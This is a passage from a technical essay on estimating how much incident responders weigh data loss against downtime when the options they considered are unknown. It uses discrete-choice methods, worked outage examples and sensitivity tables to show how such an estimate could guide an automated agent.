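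An engineer who protects data in a vignette might behave differently when angry customers are waiting. None of these studies follows the same responders from a vignette to a real outage, so the evidence is indirect.

Klein's 1997 review reports that people rarely compared options, either in simulated exercises with flight crews, British Army officers and US Navy technicians or in real air-defence incidents on Navy ships. Realistic drills therefore seem to preserve the way people decide. They may not preserve what people choose, because no customer's data is at risk in a simulator.

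Written vignettes are more doubtful because they give people time and a neat list of options, which encourage comparison. A real outage may offer neither. The shift in priorities that Maguire and Nash saw during an imaginary incident also suggests that a value of w someone states at the start may not hold six hours in.

A company could test this by comparing engineers' answers with their later decisions. Suppose an engineer's vignette answers put w between 8 and 16. Months later, the same engineer fails over to a replica that is 20 minutes behind, when a repair would have taken 90 minutes. If the engineer weighed the repair, that choice puts w below 4 and contradicts the vignette answers. Pressure may have changed the engineer's priorities, or the engineer may have expected a much longer repair. But if the engineer never thought of repairing the database, there's no contradiction. Without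 a note or an interview soon afterward, the analyst can't tell which explanation is right.

When the two sources conflict, the better one depends on the purpose. Drills and past outages are the better guide to what the night shift will do next time. For an automated agent meant to act on the team's priorities, the answers responders give when calm may be closer to what the team would want, since the agent doesn't need to copy decisions made in panic.

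## Estimating priorities when the options are only partly known

An analyst who has read Dana's log and interviewed her may still not know whether she considered read-only mode. Leaving that option out of her choice set gives a w below 16, and including it gives a w below 4. The analyst can also assign each possibility a probability and average what the failover implies about w over the two.

### Averaging over the possible choice sets

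The usual formula for this goes back to Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*:

P(c | w) = Σ P(C) × P(c | C, w)

The sum runs over every choice set C the person may have had. P(C) is the probability that they chose from C, and P(c | C, w) is the probability that someone with a data-loss weight of w picks option c from C. Aguiar and Kashaev estimate a weighted average of the same form for cereal shoppers. In the running example, the Boltzmann formula can give P(c | C, w).

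Three feasible options make seven possible choice sets, four of which contain failover. Dana's log shows that she also considered the repair, so only {F, R} and {F, R, O} remain. Crawford and colleagues recommend shortening the sum by dropping any set that lacks an option the person certainly had.

Suppose w is 2, 10 or 20, and the analyst thinks these equally likely before reading the log. Let β be 0.1, as before. The probability that Dana fails over is then:

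| Choice set | w = 2 | w = 10 | w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {F, R} | 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.119 |
| {F, R, O} | 0.731 | 0.047 | 0.0003 |
| either, with equal chances | 0.865 | 0.500 | 0.060 |

The three values of w started out equally likely, so dividing each figure by its row total gives the posterior, the analyst's updated probability for that w.

| Chance that Dana considered read-only mode | w = 2 | w = 10 | w = 20 |
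|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| one half, whatever w is | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | under 0.001 |

The middle row differs from the midpoint of the other two, which would be a 0.71 probability that w is 2, because the failover is also evidence about the choice set. Averaged over the three values of w, Dana would fail over 69% of the time if she hadn't considered read-only mode and 26% of the time if she had. Her failover therefore lowers the chance that she considered it from 50% to 27%. The analyst shouldn't put that 27% back into the formula for the same decision, because this would count the failover twice.

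The 50% has to come from another source, such as the completeness of the records. If finding nothing in the chat, the call recording or the private messages has lowered the chance that the engineer thought of read-only mode to 9%, the posterior for a w of 2 is 0.50. If drills suggest that about 29% of engineers think of it, the posterior is 0.54. The formula can use weak evidence like this, whereas a bound must either include read-only mode or exclude it.

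A range has the advantage of not depending on the 50% figure. Provided Dana picked the best option she had in mind, w is below 16, or below 4 if she considered read-only mode, however likely she was to have considered it. The Boltzmann formula allows for mistakes, so it gives a w of 20 a probability of 4%, while the range rules it out.

### When more data doesn't help

Dana's case is simple because only one option is in doubt. When several are in doubt, the analyst needs a model of how choice sets form. In a popular version that Molinari attributes to Manski, each option enters the set independently with its own probability, and at least one option is always in the set. Goeree used such a model for a market with more than 2,100 personal computers. Independence is doubtful in an outage because an engineer who opens a screen to use one control will probably notice the others on it.

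Such a model can also give weight to choice sets that a team could not have had, for example by assigning a small chance of considering read-only mode to a team whose company never built one. Crawford and colleagues warn that this mistake biases the estimates no matter how much data the researcher collects.

Even with a correct model, an analyst may be unable to determine w. Suppose a team has had thousands of outages with the example's figures. It failed over in 87% of them, used read-only mode in 13% and repaired in place in fewer than one in a thousand. A w of 2 fits this record if the team always considers failover and repair and thinks of read-only mode half the time. A w of 10 fits just as well if the team thinks of read-only mode 14% of the time and never considers repair. If the analyst knew that the team always considered repair, a w of 10 would imply repairs in about 4% of outages,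 so the record could be used to choose between the two values. Otherwise, the choice depends on the analyst's prior beliefs about the choice sets, which data from new outages cannot correct.

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, call a prior of this kind unrevisable. They propose using a single prior only for what the data can revise, which here would be how often the team makes each choice. For the rest, they use a class of priors and obtain a class of posteriors. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) applies similar reasoning to decision-makers who don't want to commit to one belief about something the data can't determine.

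For Dana's single decision, an analyst in this position could let the chance that she considered read-only mode be anything from 0 to 1, which puts the posterior for a w of 2 between 0.48 and 0.94. If the analyst can defend a chance of at most 30%, the range narrows to between 0.48 and 0.55. Bhattacharya and Martin use a similar limit for shoppers who stop considering products as prices rise. They bound the effect on consumers' welfare using the largest share of shoppers whose consideration sets might have changed.

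### When the options depend on priorities

The calculation so far assumes that Dana's chance of considering read-only mode doesn't depend on her w. Most research on unobserved choice sets similarly assumes that people's options don't depend on their hidden preferences. Crawford and colleagues note that when this assumption fails, the resulting problem resembles sample selection and arises even if the researcher can see every choice set.

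Wang illustrates the problem with a food-delivery platform. Half of its users prefer Aki, a sushi restaurant, and half prefer Bella Napoli, a pizzeria. The platform adds Chiyo, an expensive sushi restaurant from which nobody orders, and shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. Among users who see only the two original restaurants, 10% order from Aki, compared with 90% of those who also see Chiyo. Half of all users would choose Aki from either list, but these figures make Chiyo appear to make Aki far more attractive.

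Wang proves that rational people could produce any pattern of choices in this way. For each menu (the list of options someone sees) and each choice from it, Wang supposes that everyone who made that choice ranks that option above all others. Nobody has then acted against their preferences, and the assumption reproduces the observed data exactly. An odd pattern in an incident archive therefore doesn't show that responders were confused or inconsistent.

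What companies build could create the same pattern. Suppose half of the companies in a group have a w of 2 and half have a w of 10, and their teams always choose the best option available. Read-only mode is never the best option when w is below 4, so the companies with a w of 10, which care more about data, have more reason to build it. Say 90% of them have it, compared with 10% of the others. Among the companies that have read-only mode, 90% of teams use it in the example's outage. An analyst who applied that figure to every company would conclude that 90% have a w above 4, when only half do.

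A company's priorities can also affect its responders' options in less obvious ways. A company that worries about data may take frequent snapshots, which give its responders restore options that others lack. It may also keep its replica fully up to date, which makes failing over the best option at any w. Failovers at the most careful companies therefore provide no information about w, and the informative ones come from companies that tolerate a lag. Paging rules, which determine whom an alert wakes, affect which options responders can propose. If a company calls in its storage engineers whenever data is at risk, someone who knows about read-only mode is more likely to be in the channel.

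*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) shows that when the researcher can see the choice sets, dependence of this kind is harmless if everyone has the same preferences or if the sets don't depend on who is choosing. An analyst who studies one team with a constant w would meet the first condition, but one who pools reports from many companies probably wouldn't meet either.

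They also found signs of the problem in hotel bookings. Many users saw hotels that already matched their tastes and picked the cheapest, so the data exaggerated how much they cared about price. To correct for this, they tried giving each choice a weight of one divided by the probability that a person with those characteristics would see that set. Suppose that in the example above, the companies with a w of 10 are all banks and the others are all photo-sharing sites. Each bank with read-only mode gets a weight of 1/0.9, and each photo site with it gets 1/0.1. This makes the two groups equal, which is correct. The method works only if the recorded characteristics account for the link between priorities and options.

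### What Wang's bounds require

Wang needs to know how often each menu occurs, but not people's characteristics. Wang bounds the share of the whole population that would choose a particular option from a given menu. This share is at least the share of all observations in which someone chose that option from a menu containing everything on the given one. It is at most one minus the share of all observations in which the option was available but someone chose another option on the given menu.

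In the restaurant example, these limits are tight. Half of the users see each list. Across both lists, 50% of users choose Aki when Bella Napoli is available, and 50% choose Bella Napoli when Aki is available. So exactly half would choose Aki from the shorter list, and between 45% and 50% would choose it from the longer one.

The same rule gives much weaker results for the companies. Half have read-only mode, with 45% of all companies using it and 5% failing over instead. The other half don't have it, so we can't observe whether they would use it. If every company had read-only mode, the share using it could therefore be anywhere from 45% to 95%.

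Data from several markets can replace a range with a single value. Wang assumes that the platform follows the same rule in every city, and that its chance of showing someone a menu depends only on what that person would choose from it. Let x be one divided by the probability that someone who would choose Aki sees the shorter list, and let y be the equivalent for Bella Napoli. In the first city, 5% of all users see the shorter list and choose Aki, while 45% see it and choose Bella Napoli. In the second city, the figures are 6% and 36%. Scaling these up to the whole population must account for everyone, so:

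0.05x + 0.45y = 1

0.06x + 0.36y = 1

The solution is x = 10 and y = 10/9, so the platform shows the shorter list to 10% of the people who would choose Aki and 90% of those who would choose Bella Napoli. In the second city, 0.06 × 10, or 60%, would choose Aki. The method needs at least as many markets as menu options, and tastes have to differ enough between markets.

A company whose product teams share the same tools and paging rules but have different priorities might resemble Wang's set of cities. Three teams could be enough for three options. But engineers don't choose which tools to build only by predicting what each team would pick in an outage, so the assumption about the platform's rule is hard to apply here.

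The greater obstacle is that Wang observes every menu, while incident archives mostly record only the choice. In the example with two kinds of company, an archive without menus shows failover in 55% of incidents and read-only mode in 45%. All of the failovers could have come from teams without read-only mode, so the share of companies with a w above 4 could be anything from 45% to 100%. Old configuration files could show which tools each company had, but not which ones the commander thought of.

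For Dana's decision, the analyst can let the chance that she considered read-only mode vary with w. If that chance is 10% when w is 2, 50% when w is 10 and 90% when w is 20, the posterior probabilities of those values become 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01. Under the simpler assumption they were 0.61, 0.35 and 0.04, so the only large change is that a w of 20 is now much less likely. If the chance can depend on w in any way, the posterior probability that w is 2 can be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.95.

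### Outages that nobody writes up

Companies also choose which outages to record. Suppose a company writes postmortems only for outages that lose data or cause at least an hour of downtime. In the running example, it writes up every 90-minute repair and every failover, since each failover loses five minutes of writes. It doesn't write up read-only mode, which counts as 30 minutes of downtime and loses no data.

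Suppose 100 teams have all three options, and w is 2 for 60 of them and 10 for the other 40. The archive will contain 60 failovers. It will omit the 40 teams that protected their data, because that choice kept their outages below the threshold. An analyst could easily conclude that every team has a w below 4.

By the Boltzmann formula, a single team with a w of 10 and all three options uses read-only mode in 95% of these outages. Among the few outages it writes up, it chooses failover in 95% and repair in 5%. A team with the same w that had never heard of read-only mode would leave the same proportions. An analyst who correctly lists all three options but treats the archive as complete will estimate w at zero if negative values aren't allowed. If the analyst has also never heard of read-only mode, the estimate will be 10, which is correct, because the effects of the missing option and the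 missing reports cancel out.

Tomlinson and colleagues mention earlier work by Manski and Lerman on a related problem, choice-based samples, in which researchers start with an item and then find someone who chose it. Such data don't reflect how often people choose each item, and Manski and Lerman also used weights to correct for this. If a company writes up one in four of its read-only outages, an analyst can count each of those reports four times. If it writes up none, the analyst has no reports to weight and has to go back to alerts or support tickets, which may cover outages that never got a report.

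### Whose priorities the estimate describes

If the company decides which tools exist, a manager writes the rules, and an engineer makes the choice, their decisions may reveal different values of w. Suppose the company built read-only mode for outages like the one in the example. That would suggest the company's w is above 4, because below that the mode would never be the best option. A manager then writes a rule against failing over when the replica is more than ten minutes behind. This cutoff implies a w of about 2 if the manager had read-only mode in mind as the alternative, or about 8 if it was a 90-minute repair. Dana considers all three options and fails over at a lag of five minutes, so her w is below 4.

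An analyst who assumes a single w for all three people's decisions will find a contradiction, since w can't be both above and below 4. But a company can care more about data than its night shift does. Dana might also care more about downtime because her manager judges her on it.

Dana's choice is the right basis for predicting what she will do next time, but not for deciding what an agent should do on the company's behalf. Averaging the three values wouldn't help. The analyst should therefore label every estimate of w with a name or role, and avoid phrases like "the operator's priorities" when several people shaped the options.

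### Reporting the result

Adding assumptions one at a time works well for bounding w. For a posterior, sensitivity analysis, which Molinari calls a complementary approach, is a better fit. It starts with a complete model and relaxes the assumptions that seem most doubtful.

For Dana's decision, the complete model has equal priors, a β of 0.1 and a 50% chance that she considered read-only mode. Suppose the result will guide an agent that faces the same outage with all three options available. Because utility falls in proportion to w, the agent can choose using only the average w. It should fail over if the average is below 4 and use read-only mode if it is above 4.

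| Assumption changed | Probability that w = 2 | Average w | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.61 | 5.6 | read-only mode |
| she didn't consider read-only mode | 0.48 | 6.7 | read-only mode |
| she did consider it | 0.94 | 2.5 | failover |
| chance rises with w (10%, 50%, 90%) | 0.65 | 4.8 | read-only mode |
| β is 0.05 | 0.55 | 6.6 | read-only mode |
| β is 0.2 | 0.65 | 4.9 | read-only mode |
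| priors are 60%, 30% and 10% | 0.77 | 3.9 | failover |

With the other assumptions unchanged, the agent chooses failover instead once the chance that Dana considered read-only mode exceeds about 83%. This threshold is more useful than the posterior because a reader who knows the team can judge whether a chance that high is plausible without settling on an exact figure. The last row shows that a fairly small change in the priors also reverses the choice. An analyst without good grounds for the priors should say that this one decision doesn't settle what the agent should do.

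Sometimes an analyst can't choose between a model in which the choice set is known and one in which it isn't. *Uncertain identification* proposes averaging the models, weighted by their probability given the data, and reporting the whole set of resulting averages. This would suit a case where the configuration files suggest, but don't prove, that read-only mode was broken on the night of the outage.

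Whichever method the analyst uses, the report should show the assumed choice set for each decision and the evidence for every option. It should also give the consequences the responders expected and identify which of those figures came from records and which are guesses.

The analyst should also count the decisions that don't help estimate w. Suppose an archive contains 200 decision points. In 150 of them, nothing shows that the responders had a second option in mind. In another 30, they chose something that was best at any w, such as failing over to an up-to-date replica. The remaining 20 all imply a w below 16. Reporting only that all 20 informative decisions put w below 16 would be accurate, but a reader might think that the whole archive supports this bound. Those 20 may also be unusual, since teams seem more likely to compare options in long, unfamiliar outages.

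Software can hide this problem by producing a number for every decision. If Dana had considered only failover, she would have chosen it with probability 1 at every w, so the posterior would equal the prior. A program would still print an average w of 10.7, which is just the average of the prior values 2, 10 and 20. The report should list that decision as inconclusive.
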